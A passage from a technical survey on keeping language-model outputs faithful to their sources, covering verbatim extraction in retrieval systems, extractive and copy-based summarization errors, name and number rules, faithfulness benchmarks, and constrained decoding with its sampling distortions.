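| Mistral Small, with a prompt for longer extracts | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

A system that invents no words can therefore still select the wrong text. About a third of the words the best system marked were irrelevant, and it missed more than half of the relevant ones.

Of the 100 passages, 53 contained nothing relevant to the question. The classifier marked nothing in 60, so at least seven of its empty answers were wrong. Mistral Small, with the prompt for longer extracts, returned nothing for only 35, so it extracted text from at least 18 passages that had nothing relevant. One query asked how many training examples remained after researchers downsampled (reduced) a hate speech dataset. A passage on a related dataset gave many statistics but didn't mention downsampling. The classifier correctly marked nothing, while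 four other systems extracted text about dataset sizes or merged labels.

The test has only 20 distinct queries, too few to settle which system is best. The researchers labelled the passages themselves. They also compared thresholds for the classifier on the same 100 pairs, which may have raised the classifier's score slightly.

An earlier version of VerbatimRAG showed the opposite pattern. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used it to answer questions about hospital records. The classifier had higher recall than a language model (0.91 compared with 0.73) but lower precision (0.46 compared with 0.56). Whether a classifier marks too much or too little thus depends on its training and threshold, which developers can adjust.

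### Remaining failures and how to test for them

If a model points at the wrong passage, it returns a genuine quotation that doesn't answer the question. Comparing the quotation with the source won't reveal the mistake, because the quotation is accurate. An evaluator needs questions for which people have marked the right passages, including some where another passage uses similar words. The evaluator should score the choice of document separately, because choosing different lines can't correct an answer taken from the wrong document.

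A missing condition is harder to notice, because the quotation does answer the question. If the system returns only line 1 of the leaflet, a patient with severe kidney disease reads "5 mg daily" and takes twice the right dose. In *SafeLLM*, one answer about when to discharge a patient with a kidney stone left out the stone's size and position, which had to be looked up in a separate table. A quoted sentence can also leave its subject unclear. In an example from *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the question was about the Great Barrier Reef, but the cited sentence did not make clear which reef it described. To catch such failures, an evaluator can list the conditions each answer needs and count how many appear in the output, or ask a reader who sees only the quotation to say whom or what it applies to. Joining several copied sentences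 can distort their meaning further.

A quotation from an outdated source can be exact, relevant and complete, yet give a dose that has since changed. Yeung warns that a collection may contain several revisions of the same document. An evaluator can test for this by adding two versions of a guideline that differ in one dose and checking that the system quotes only the current one. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* (2025), an article by VerbatimRAG's developers, shows how to filter documents by year. Such a filter would still let through a recent guideline that its publisher had withdrawn, so the collection also needs a record of which version is in force.

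When the source contains no answer, a system may return the closest passage anyway. The prompts in *SafeLLM* encourage this by instructing the model to choose the nearest guideline even if none fits well, and to include doubtful lines. To test for this, an evaluator can delete the lines that answer a question, ask the question again and count how often the system returns nothing. The test should also include the questions with those lines intact, so that it measures coverage too.

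Free text around a quotation can claim more than the quotation supports. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims paired with quotations that had passed an exact check. Under a strict standard, the quotations supported 79.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 62.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 36.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Under a lenient standard, they supported at least 87% of each model's claims, so most of the strict failures were probably partial overstatements. Another language model made these judgments, so the exact rates are uncertain.

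Even a short introduction to copied text can mislead. In the early version of VerbatimRAG, a language model wrote a template, which software then filled with copied sentences. In one example, the template began "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and one of the copied sentences below it described how well the wound was healing. The healing came after the operation, so it could not have been a reason for it. The task also limited answers to 75 words, and a model rewrote any that were longer. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten answers were no longer purely verbatim.

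An evaluator can test the free text by splitting it into claims and judging each one against the quotation alone. A model can help if it does this as a separate task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined one group of 43 claims in which models described an earlier paper as fully or almost fully answering a question, and found that 34 were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34. People should still review a sample, since GPT-5's mistakes with legal citations show that a model can confirm support that isn't there.

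Developers can remove this risk by using fixed templates instead of model-written text. A neutral heading such as "Relevant passages" doesn't describe what the passages show. However, the system can then only present passages, leaving the user to combine them. VerbatimRAG's developers therefore recommend ordinary generation for questions that require synthesis, such as "What are the main themes of these documents?"

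## Summarizing a source without adding to it

A question-answering system that returns lines can leave the user to combine them, but a summarizer has to combine the content itself. Suppose a source has three sentences:

1. Dr Patel runs the clinic.
2. His deputy, Dr Lee, joined in May.
3. In June he gave a patient 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

A good summary is "The clinic's new deputy gave a patient ten times the intended dose." The source supports this sentence, although the words "new", "ten times" and "intended" do not appear in it. "New" comes from comparing the months in sentences 2 and 3, and "ten times" comes from dividing 50 by 5. A rule that ties each output word to one place in the source would exclude this summary. No program can test exactly whether a source written in ordinary language supports a sentence.

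People reword and rearrange a lot when they summarize. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries condensed the source more, used a wider vocabulary and followed the source's order less closely. Constraining a summarizer so that it cannot add content its source lacks also limits how freely it can reword and rearrange.

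### Summaries made of copied sentences

An extractive summarizer works like line selection: it chooses sentences from the source, and software copies them. Such a system could leave out sentence 2 of the example:

"Dr Patel runs the clinic. In June he gave a patient 50 mg instead of 5 mg."

Both sentences are copied exactly from the source, where both are true. Together they make Dr Lee's mistake look like Dr Patel's, because "he" now seems to refer to Dr Patel, the only person named.

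In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often such problems occur. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles, and four annotators, including two of the researchers, checked the 1,600 summaries for five types of unfaithfulness. In the table, "coreference" is the link between a word such as "he" or "that" and what it refers to, and "discourse" is the connection between neighbouring statements. Three of the examples come from an article about a plan to clear trash from Mount Everest.

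| Problem | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | "he" refers to Dr Patel instead of Dr Lee | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | the summary opens with "That's why", but the reason is missing | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | "More than 200 climbers have died" runs on into "to clean up the trash" | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | the summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% |
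| Other misleading information | the selection suggests that the wrong people won an eating contest | 4.9% |

In total, 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one of these problems. The count for misleading information includes only summaries in which both annotators saw a problem. In another 70 summaries, only one annotator did.

The problems range from a confusing opening "But" to the false accusation in the Patel summary. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary say something the source does not support, and together they affected at most 81 summaries, or 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies of free summarizers on the same kind of news, which found about 30% and 42% of summaries unfaithful. Those studies used different definitions and systems that are now old, so the comparison is rough. Copying seems to prevent many false statements, but not all.

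The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. Those sentences need little earlier context, and keeping them together preserves the references between them. The two systems with the most problems had access to the human-written summary and picked the sentences or fragments that overlapped with it most. They scored best on word overlap, a common measure of summary quality, but often took text from the middle of an article, where a "he" or "but" depends on what came before.

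Software could add the previous sentence whenever a selected one begins with such a word. In the Patel example, it would need to recognize the "he" in sentence 3 and restore sentence 2, which would make the summary as long as the source. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the unclear word with the right name instead. Their program flagged 32 references as incorrect. Of these, 28 were in fact incorrect, and the program correctly repaired 16 of those. It missed more than half of the errors the annotators had found.

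### Copying mixed with free words

A copy mechanism lets a free generator take words from the source as it writes. The best-known version, the pointer-generator network, comes from *Get To The Point* (2017). At each step it computes two sets of probabilities, one for the words in its vocabulary and one for the words in the source. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) writes the mixture as

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

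Here P_vocab(w) is the probability of writing w freely, and P_copy(w) is the total attention on the places in the source where w occurs. The weight p_gen sets the balance between them, and the network recalculates it for every word.

If p_gen were exactly zero, the system could write only source words. But the network computes it with a sigmoid function, which is greater than zero for any finite input. P_vocab comes from a softmax, so it is never zero either. Therefore, for every word w in the vocabulary,

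P(w) ≥ p_gen × P_vocab(w) > 0

The permitted set thus contains everything the free generator could write, as well as source words missing from the vocabulary, such as rare names. *Get To The Point* presents the ability to write these extra words as one of the design's main advantages.

A system that mostly copies can still invent a name under greedy decoding. Suppose p_gen, the weight on generating rather than copying, is 0.4 and the next word is a doctor's surname. The generating part gives "Smith" a probability of 0.9 and gives zero to "Patel" and "Lee", the two names in the source. The copying part gives "Patel" 0.55 and "Lee" 0.45. The mixture gives "Smith" 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, "Patel" 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and "Lee" 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so the system writes "Smith".

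A developer can restore the guarantee by fixing p_gen at zero (*Point-less*, 2019). The output then contains only source words, but the system can arrange them in any order, such as "Dr Patel gave a patient 50 mg".

Other designs encourage a summarizer to use the right names without excluding wrong ones. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a French system that extracts names from the source and puts them at the start of the decoder's input. The decoder can still write any other name. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020) requires the summary to include certain words from the source, but this does not prevent the model from adding others. In one of its examples, requiring "greece" also led the model to add "london" and "saturday".

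### Limiting names, numbers and terms

A narrower rule lets the model choose its own wording but requires every name and number in the summary to appear in the source. The table shows this rule applied to the clinic example.

| Output | Allowed by the rule | Supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr Smith gave a patient 50 mg instead of 5 mg" | no | no |
| "Dr Patel gave a patient 50 mg instead of 5 mg" | yes | no |
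| "Dr Lee gave a patient 5 mg instead of 50 mg" | yes | no |
| "Dr Lee resigned" | yes | no |
| "Dr Lee gave a patient ten times the intended dose" | no | yes |

The rule removes invented people and amounts, but it still permits invented events, false links between real people and amounts, and real names or numbers in the wrong role. It also excludes the results of correct calculations.

Hartman, Bapat and colleagues (2023), in *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients*, tested a similar rule for medical terms. Before summarizing a clinical note, their software builds a list of banned terms:

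banned terms = medical dictionary − (terms in the note + their synonyms)

If a candidate summary contains a banned term, the software sets its score to minus infinity, and the search continues with another candidate. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that a patient had "altered mental status and hypotension", which the admission note did not mention. The constrained model instead listed mitral regurgitation and diabetes, which were in the note.

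The ban had a small overall effect. A learned checker flagged 42.4% of sentences in summaries of patients' histories without the ban and 40.6% with it. For summaries of daily notes, the share fell from 28.8% to 26.7%. These rates are doubtful because the checker was trained on news. It also flagged 42.2% of the sentences that TextRank, a system that only copies, chose from daily notes. Two physicians compared 25 automated hospital summaries with physicians' own and rated the automated ones 6.4 out of 10 for factual accuracy and the physicians' 8.6.

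Hartman and colleagues also found errors that the rule does not cover. The system sometimes named the wrong surgeon, often one who appeared frequently in the training data, or swapped the dates of two procedures. Extending the rule to names would exclude any surgeon missing from the patient's record, but it would not prevent the date swap, because both dates are in the record.

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps explain why free summarizers invent such details. A news article reported that a football club had signed a player called Graham, without giving his first name or position. The model's summary called him "midfielder Scott Graham", signed "on loan until the end of the season". He was Brian Graham, a striker on a free transfer. In a sample of 43 training summaries about signings, 88% gave the player's position, so the model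 learned that leaving it out was unusual. If it gives omission a probability of 12%, any position with a higher probability scores better under its training objective. A name rule would exclude "Scott", unless the article mentioned another Scott, but would permit "midfielder" and "on loan" because they are ordinary words.

King and colleagues tried to block unsupported words of every kind. Their method, PINOCCHIO, allows a word if the model predicts it with high confidence, if the model's attention is on similar words in the source, or if the word is very common. When no likely word passes, the method goes back a step and tries another path, and after too many failures it writes no summary. These tests measure support only indirectly, so an unsupported word can pass.

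Human raters judged 28.7% of the original model's news summaries fully consistent with the source, compared with 42.2% of PINOCCHIO's. But PINOCCHIO produced only 211 summaries, while the original model produced 282, so the number of fully consistent summaries rose only from about 81 to 89. The number with some inconsistency fell from about 201 to 122. Much of the improvement came from not producing a summary, which is useful only if the reader can manage without one.

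A rule about which numbers a summary may contain must specify whether to allow numbers calculated from the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose a measure that accepts a number if it is identical to one in the source, within 5% of one, or derived from several by arithmetic. It also matches dates written in different ways. A rule that required exact matches would reject "approximately 2.5 million" where the source gives 2,487,000, or a half-year total of $2.5 billion where the source gives quarterly figures of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion.

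Each exception also permits new errors. A 5% tolerance would accept 2015 for 2020 if the software treated years as ordinary numbers. The financial articles in the *CHI* study contained 11.4 quantities on average. Eleven numbers form 55 pairs, so allowing only the sum and difference of each pair adds as many as 110 permitted values, and a wrong figure is more likely to match one of them by chance.

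Katwe and colleagues score the names, numbers and relations in a summary separately. The three scores had an average correlation of only 0.148, so a summary with accurate names and numbers may still get relations wrong. The scores partly reflect how closely a summary matches a human-written one, so they do not measure only how well the source supports the summary.

An evaluator can test for errors that a summarizer can make even when it uses only the names and numbers in its source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives instructions for writing test texts with at least three entities of the same type, similar names and interleaved figures, so that a summarizer might easily attribute one company's revenue to another. A system restricted to the source's names and numbers could still fail every such text.

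### Selecting passages and rewriting them

A two-stage system selects passages and then has an unconstrained generator rewrite them. In *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025), the first stage marks passages that answer a user's question. Software checks that each passage is an exact, continuous extract that meets a minimum length. A language model then receives only these passages, without the question, guesses the question and writes an answer.

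The exact check guarantees only what the second model reads. That model can still write any string from any selection, so the whole system permits the same outputs as a free generator.

Rewriting can also turn a selection error into an explicit false statement. If the first stage selects only sentences 1 and 3 of the clinic example, the second stage could reasonably produce "Dr Patel gave a patient ten times the intended dose." A reader who saw the two original sentences copied instead might wonder whom "he" meant. A checker might also accept the new sentence if it compared it only with the selected passages, so an evaluator should compare the final text with the whole source.

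Selecting passages first did not reduce accuracy in Cherubin and Paverd's tests. Their two-step version scored 95% and 89% for correctness on two question sets, as judged by language models, compared with 94% and 86% for a system that answered directly from the documents. The design also gives developers a record of which passages the writing step received, which helps them find where an error began.

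In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), a model generates text first, and software then selects sentences that fit a length limit, using a factuality score for each. Nothing rewrites the selected sentences, so no new errors enter after the check. But a model wrote them, and the score is only an estimate, so the summary can still include a fabricated sentence that scored high.

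### How faithful free summarizers are

No design that allows new wording can guarantee a supported summary, so it matters how often unconstrained models fail. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) introduced PIC-Bench, which gives a model a list of short claims and asks for a text based only on them. Six of its eight tasks require the model to include every claim. In the other two, one of which is news summarization, it may leave claims out.

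One language model splits each output into claims, and another checks whether each claim means the same as a supplied claim. Precision is the share of output claims that match a supplied claim, and recall is the share of supplied claims that appear in the output. The first six tasks use F1, and the other two use precision alone.

He and colleagues report that leading models hallucinated in over 70% of outputs. This figure comes from the six tasks that require every claim, and it counts any output with an F1 below 100% as a hallucination, even if the output adds nothing and only omits one claim. GPT-4o, the best of the existing models, had a perfect score on 27.9% of outputs. On the news task, where omissions are allowed, 84.0% of its summaries were fully supported.

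Length explains some of the difference between tasks. If a model handled each claim correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every claim right in about 8% of texts with 50 claims and 54% of texts with 12. Similarly, GPT-4o scored perfectly on 7.7% of biographies, which had about 50 claims each, and 47.3% of explanations, which had about 12.

The test can also reject valid synthesis, because each output claim has to match a supplied claim. No claim in the clinic example means "ten times the intended dose", so a judge applying the definition exactly would count that summary as unsupported.

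He and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to follow the list of claims it was given more closely. After ordinary training on examples, they randomly removed some claims from each list and had the model write a new text from the shorter list. This gave the model a better and a worse response to each list, because the new text omits claims from the full list and the original text includes claims missing from the shorter one.

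Average F1 rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, slightly above GPT-4o's 90.5%. More than two fifths of the increase came from one of the six tasks, writing biographies that deliberately mix up famous people's lives, where the score rose from 23.7% to 81.0%. On the two tasks that allow omissions, training made unsupported claims much rarer, raising average precision from 73.6% to 93.3%, but only 52.9% of outputs were fully supported, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

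These models date from 2024, and the measured rate depends heavily on the judge and the documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes two tests by Vectara, an AI company. In the older one, models summarize articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, and a trained detector called HHEM checks the summaries for hallucinations. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's rate on this test was 1.5% in December 2024. The newer test, FaithJudge, uses a language model given examples of errors marked by people, and covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4o's rate was 15.85%, and the lowest listed was 6.26%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's rate on FaithJudge is about ten times its rate on the older test, so neither rate is very informative without a description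 of how the test works. Vectara has since introduced a harder set of articles for newer models.

Judges also differ in how much inference they allow. *AgenticSum* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, labels a statement as hallucinated unless the source supports it explicitly and unambiguously. Its instructions prohibit plausible inference, so calling Dr Lee "new" could count as a hallucination.

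Even two automatic measures of faithfulness, AlignScore and SummaC, can disagree about the same summaries. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with and without instructions to reason step by step. Averaged over eight collections, reasoning lowered AlignScore from 72.18 to 60.89 but SummaC only from 34.13 to 33.01. On scientific papers, AlignScore fell from 56.25 to 7.46 while SummaC rose from 25.24 to 40.54. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning made the summaries less faithful.

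Liu and colleagues' June 2026 study used human judges and more recent models. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who or what had written it. Human summaries scored higher than every model's on faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human summaries on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The human lead in faithfulness and informativeness grew when the researchers used newly written human summaries that no model could have seen in training.

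The study also split summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources, which tests whether the claims are true rather than whether they are faithful to the source. Human summaries again scored higher. When the researchers checked claims only against the source, human summaries scored below the models' average on one of the five collections, a set of science news whose instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. Human summaries therefore contain additions too, and a designer who wants none has to tell human writers so as well.

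### Copying and readability

Free summarizers might be faithful mainly when they copy. One way to test this is to measure copying and support separately. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two measures of copying:

coverage = total length of copied fragments / length of the output

density = sum of the squared lengths of copied fragments / length of the output

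A ten-word answer that contains one copied run of eight words has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 64/10 = 6.4. If the eight copied words are instead in four separate runs of two, coverage is still 0.8 but density falls to 16/10 = 1.6. High density indicates long quotations, while high coverage with low density may mean that the system has rearranged the source's words.

Across six models answering 839 questions from supplied text, those that copied more had fewer unsupported passages. However, six models is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Long and colleagues also prompted individual models to copy to different degrees. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3, averaged over three collections of questions. The support score comes from two automatic checkers. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

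| Instruction | Support score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 74.6 | 31.3 |
| Use only copied sentences, reordered | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Add short links between copied sentences | 80.5 | 32.8 |
| Revise repeatedly, balancing copying and fluency | 88.9 | 26.1 |

Of the four methods, using only copied sentences gave the highest support but the least fluent text. Adding short links, meant to connect sentences without adding facts, improved fluency but lowered support by about ten points. The links also lowered support in two of the other three models tested. Repeated revision kept most of the support and produced the most fluent text, so the trade-off between support and fluency is not fixed. All of these methods relied on prompts, so none guaranteed exact copying.

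The checkers may also overstate the benefit of copying if they score text higher because it resembles the source. Their scores for copied text are also inconsistent. On one collection, the copied-sentence answers scored 92.9 with one checker and 75.5 with the other.

Copying all the supplied claims gives perfect F1 but follows instructions poorly. He et al. tested a system that joined the claims together, and its texts averaged 2.01 out of 5 when a model rated how well they followed instructions, compared with 3.92 for the trained 8-billion-parameter model. On the news summaries, where the instructions set a word limit, the copying system scored 1.06.

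Earlier research found a similar trade-off in summarization. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models made factual errors more often as they moved from copying sentences to combining and rewording them. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) cites later work in which models that reworded more were less faithful.

A method that claims to improve faithfulness may therefore only make a model copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested for this by comparing each system with a control that copied to the same degree. The recent methods they examined were not consistently more faithful than the control, so some of the improvement came from copying. They then trained a selector to choose, for each document, the summary that was both most faithful and most reworded. On two collections, the summaries it chose copied less than a standard system's, and human judges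 still found them more faithful.

In Liu and colleagues' study, human summaries had more varied wording and rearranged the source more than the models' summaries did, yet readers rated the human summaries as more faithful. Those measures do not count copied phrases directly, but the results suggest that staying close to the source was not enough to make the models as faithful as people.

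## Restricting a language model's tokens during generation

A program can exactly check some parts of freely worded text, such as a dose, a diagnosis code or a citation. Constrained decoding enforces rules on these parts while a language model writes. At each step, software blocks every token that would break a rule. Developers can apply this method to a general-purpose model without retraining it.

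### From a rule to a list of allowed tokens

Suppose a form's dose field must contain one or more digits, a space and "mg". A developer writes this rule as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, and software compiles it into a finite automaton.

| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a digit |
| 1 | "5" or "50" | a digit or a space |
| 2 | "50 " | "m" |
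| 3 | "50 m" | "g" |
| 4 | "50 mg" | the end of the output |

In the loop that Koo and colleagues describe, the software finds the tokens that are valid in the current state and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which researchers call masking. The model picks one of the remaining tokens, and the software moves to the state that token leads to.

A masked token has a probability of zero, and the softmax rescales the others to add up to one (renormalization). For example, if the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.6 for "Take", 0.3 for "5" and 0.1 for "50", and the rule bars "Take", the probability of "5" rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and that of "50" to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

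Every finished output then obeys the rule. But this rule allows any number of digits, so the model could keep writing them until it reaches its length limit. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models, especially small ones, sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. The software must therefore also reject unfinished outputs.

### Tokens and characters

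The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens, which can contain several characters. The token " mg" takes the automaton from state 1 to state 4 in one step. The token " mg/kg" begins the same way but breaks the rule at the slash, so the software must block it. In computer code, one token can contain the end of a variable's name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark.

Koo and colleagues solve this with a second machine that reads tokens and writes out their characters. They join it to the rule's automaton to produce a new automaton that reads tokens directly. The new automaton accepts every way of splitting a valid text into tokens, so the model can write "50" as one token or as "5" and "0". Forcing the model to split text only where the rule does can reduce quality. The model still can't write a character that none of its tokens contains.

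JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, allows objects to contain other objects. A finite automaton can't match opening and closing braces at every possible depth because it has a fixed number of states. A push-down automaton can, because it also has a stack. It adds each opening brace to the stack, removes one for each closing brace, and lets the output end only when the stack is empty.

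These checks now add little time to generation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a JSON rule slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on a current system. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) compared two widely used tools and found that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a rule, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average.

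### Prefix trees

When the permitted outputs form a list, software can store them in a prefix tree (or trie), in which items that begin the same way share a branch. Suppose a patient's record lists metformin, metoprolol and aspirin. The first token can only be "met" or "asp". After "met", the tree allows only "formin" or "oprolol", so the model can't write "methadone" even if it assigns that word a higher probability.

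Lists of allowed outputs can be very long. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) applies prefix trees to the full 2026 list of US diagnosis codes. A standard method ran out of time on the same list. All the constrained outputs were valid. In a separate test with made-up names of software tools, an unconstrained model never reproduced a listed name exactly, even with three retries.

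*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) uses a tree of customs codes, and *GRAFT* (2026) uses a tree of identifiers for scientific papers. In *GRAFT*, several papers can share an identifier, so the software also needs a rule for ordering them. Following a tree's branches one by one can be slow on the chips that run language models, and *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) addresses this problem.

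### Format rules and source rules

The dose rule and the drug list use the same mechanism but give different guarantees. The dose rule controls only the form of the output, so it accepts "500 mg" even if the dose in the record is "5 mg". The drug list comes from the record, so it excludes every drug that isn't in the record.

A rule that only restricts a model's tokens to a valid citation format does not stop it from fabricating citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations written by ten language models against three databases and found matches for 40,529 of them, or 58%. Some of the others may be real works that the databases lacked. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), some fabricated citations combined real surnames into author lists that belong to no paper, and some had identifiers that looked right but did not exist.

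A rule built from the supplied sources can prevent citations to sources that were not supplied. Citeformer, a citation tool, limits each citation marker to the sources in the prompt, according to its *Guarantees* documentation. In one test, the prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model always cited them without the constraint and never with it. The rule does not ensure that the cited source supports the sentence, so citeformer uses a learned checker for that. One setting requires a citation for every sentence and by default cuts off any sentence longer than 240 characters, sometimes mid-clause.

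Map search provides a larger example. In *Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer searches on Tencent Map, a Chinese service, by writing the identifier of a place in a database of more than 10 million. Each identifier starts with tokens for a square on the map, followed by tokens that describe the place, so the identifiers of nearby places begin alike. With this many places, an unconstrained model is prone to inventing some, so Chen and colleagues restricted its choices to places that exist and have plausible locations.

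The model can still choose the wrong place. Someone who asks for a park for a romantic date could get a real car park. *Generative Retrieval under Real-Time Supply Constraints in Local Commerce* (2026) similarly notes that its tree excludes ineligible products but does not show that the remaining ones are relevant. The tree also describes supply at the moment of the request, so the model can still return an item that sells out a second later.

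Developers can apply the same method to knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links such as "Canberra – capital of – Australia". *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) puts paths through the graph into a prefix tree, so the model can write only paths that exist. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) switches the constraint on for each fact and off for the text in between, so the model could quote a real fact about Canberra and then draw a false conclusion from it.

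Koo and colleagues also provide a ready-made rule that limits the output to a passage from a given text. If the rule covers the whole output, a general-purpose model has the same guarantee as a system that copies passages verbatim.

### Why masking distorts the choice

Masking removes a token only if no valid output can follow it. It does not account for how likely the model is to continue in a valid way. Suppose the model's most likely answer is "methadone", which is not on the patient's list. The model gives "met" a probability of 0.9, but then gives the two endings that would complete a listed drug a combined probability of only 0.01. It gives "asp" a probability of 0.1, followed by "irin" with a probability of 0.9.

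| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | Share with masking | Share among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "met" | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B, "asp" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

Both tokens can lead to a listed drug, so masking removes neither, and the model picks "met" 90% of the time. At the next step, masking removes "hadone", so the model has to finish with "formin" or "oprolol". If the model instead generated text without masking and the software kept only the valid outputs, about 91% of those would be "aspirin". Masking has replaced an unlisted drug with one to which the model gave a low probability, and this is harder to notice than "methadone" because the new drug is on the patient's list.

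*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule for choosing the next token v:

p(v | text so far, valid output) = p(v | text so far) × h(text so far, v) / h(text so far)

Here h is the probability that the model, generating without restrictions from that point, will finish with a valid output. At the start, h is 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099, so the correct probability of "asp" is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099, or 91%.

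The distortion can occur even when a model doesn't favor any token. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a rule that accepts 17 strings of five digits: 00000, and every string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. A model that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each digit should produce each valid string with a probability of 1/17. With masking, half of its outputs are 00000, because the rule allows only zeros after a first 0.

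### Sampling corrections

The simplest fix is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without restrictions and software discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This exactly preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs. It takes about ten attempts on average in the drug example, but would take about a million if only one output in a million were valid.

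Other methods estimate h, because calculating it exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, which is usually impractical. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp, a method that learns from previous attempts. If "met" nearly always led to "methadone" in those attempts, ASAp gives "met" less weight. The estimate can be poor if the attempts missed many valid outputs. The paper's own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes a changed version. It accepts or rejects each change based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, so the outputs gradually approach the right proportions.

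*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the constraint active. The model writes valid candidates, receives a reward for each complete output and learns to avoid openings that lead to bad endings. For a list of only three drugs, it is simpler to calculate the probability of each complete name and compare the results.

These methods aim to improve the choice among valid outputs, but none can guarantee the right one. In this example, if the doctor had said "metformin", an exact correction would make the answer worse because the model gives "aspirin" a higher probability.

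### Drafting before constraining

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the distortion by how much probability the model gives to allowed tokens. Let α_t be the total probability of all allowed tokens at step t before masking. The probability of a valid output y under masking is then

P_masked(y) = P(y) / (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_T)

For "aspirin", this is 0.09 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.1, as in the table. Reddy and colleagues total log(1/α_t) for each masked output and call the average of these totals the "projection tax". In the drug example it is about 4.2, compared with 2.3 for an exact correction. It is high when a model has to begin with a brace but would otherwise probably begin with an ordinary sentence. It may also help explain why limiting vision-language models to one script damaged some of them so badly.

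One remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft first. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and a model writes the final version with masking on. The draft makes the right structured output more probable, so masking has less to change. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. It answered 27 with masking alone, but gave the correct answer, 14, after writing a draft.

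On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 15.24% to 39.04%, and that of a model with 14 billion parameters from 86.43% to 95.15%. Average accuracy across six models and four collections rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Reddy and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its format is also valid.

The draft is unconstrained, so it can contain invented values. A format rule would let those values through to the final version. A source rule would exclude any item that the source lacks, but the model might then replace it with a wrong item from the list.

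### Whether masking or the prompt reduces accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much masking lowers accuracy. Developers who use masking usually also ask for the format in the prompt, and either could affect the answer. To separate the two effects, Reddy and colleagues tested six models on MATH500, a harder collection of mathematics problems, and scored only whether the answer was right. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

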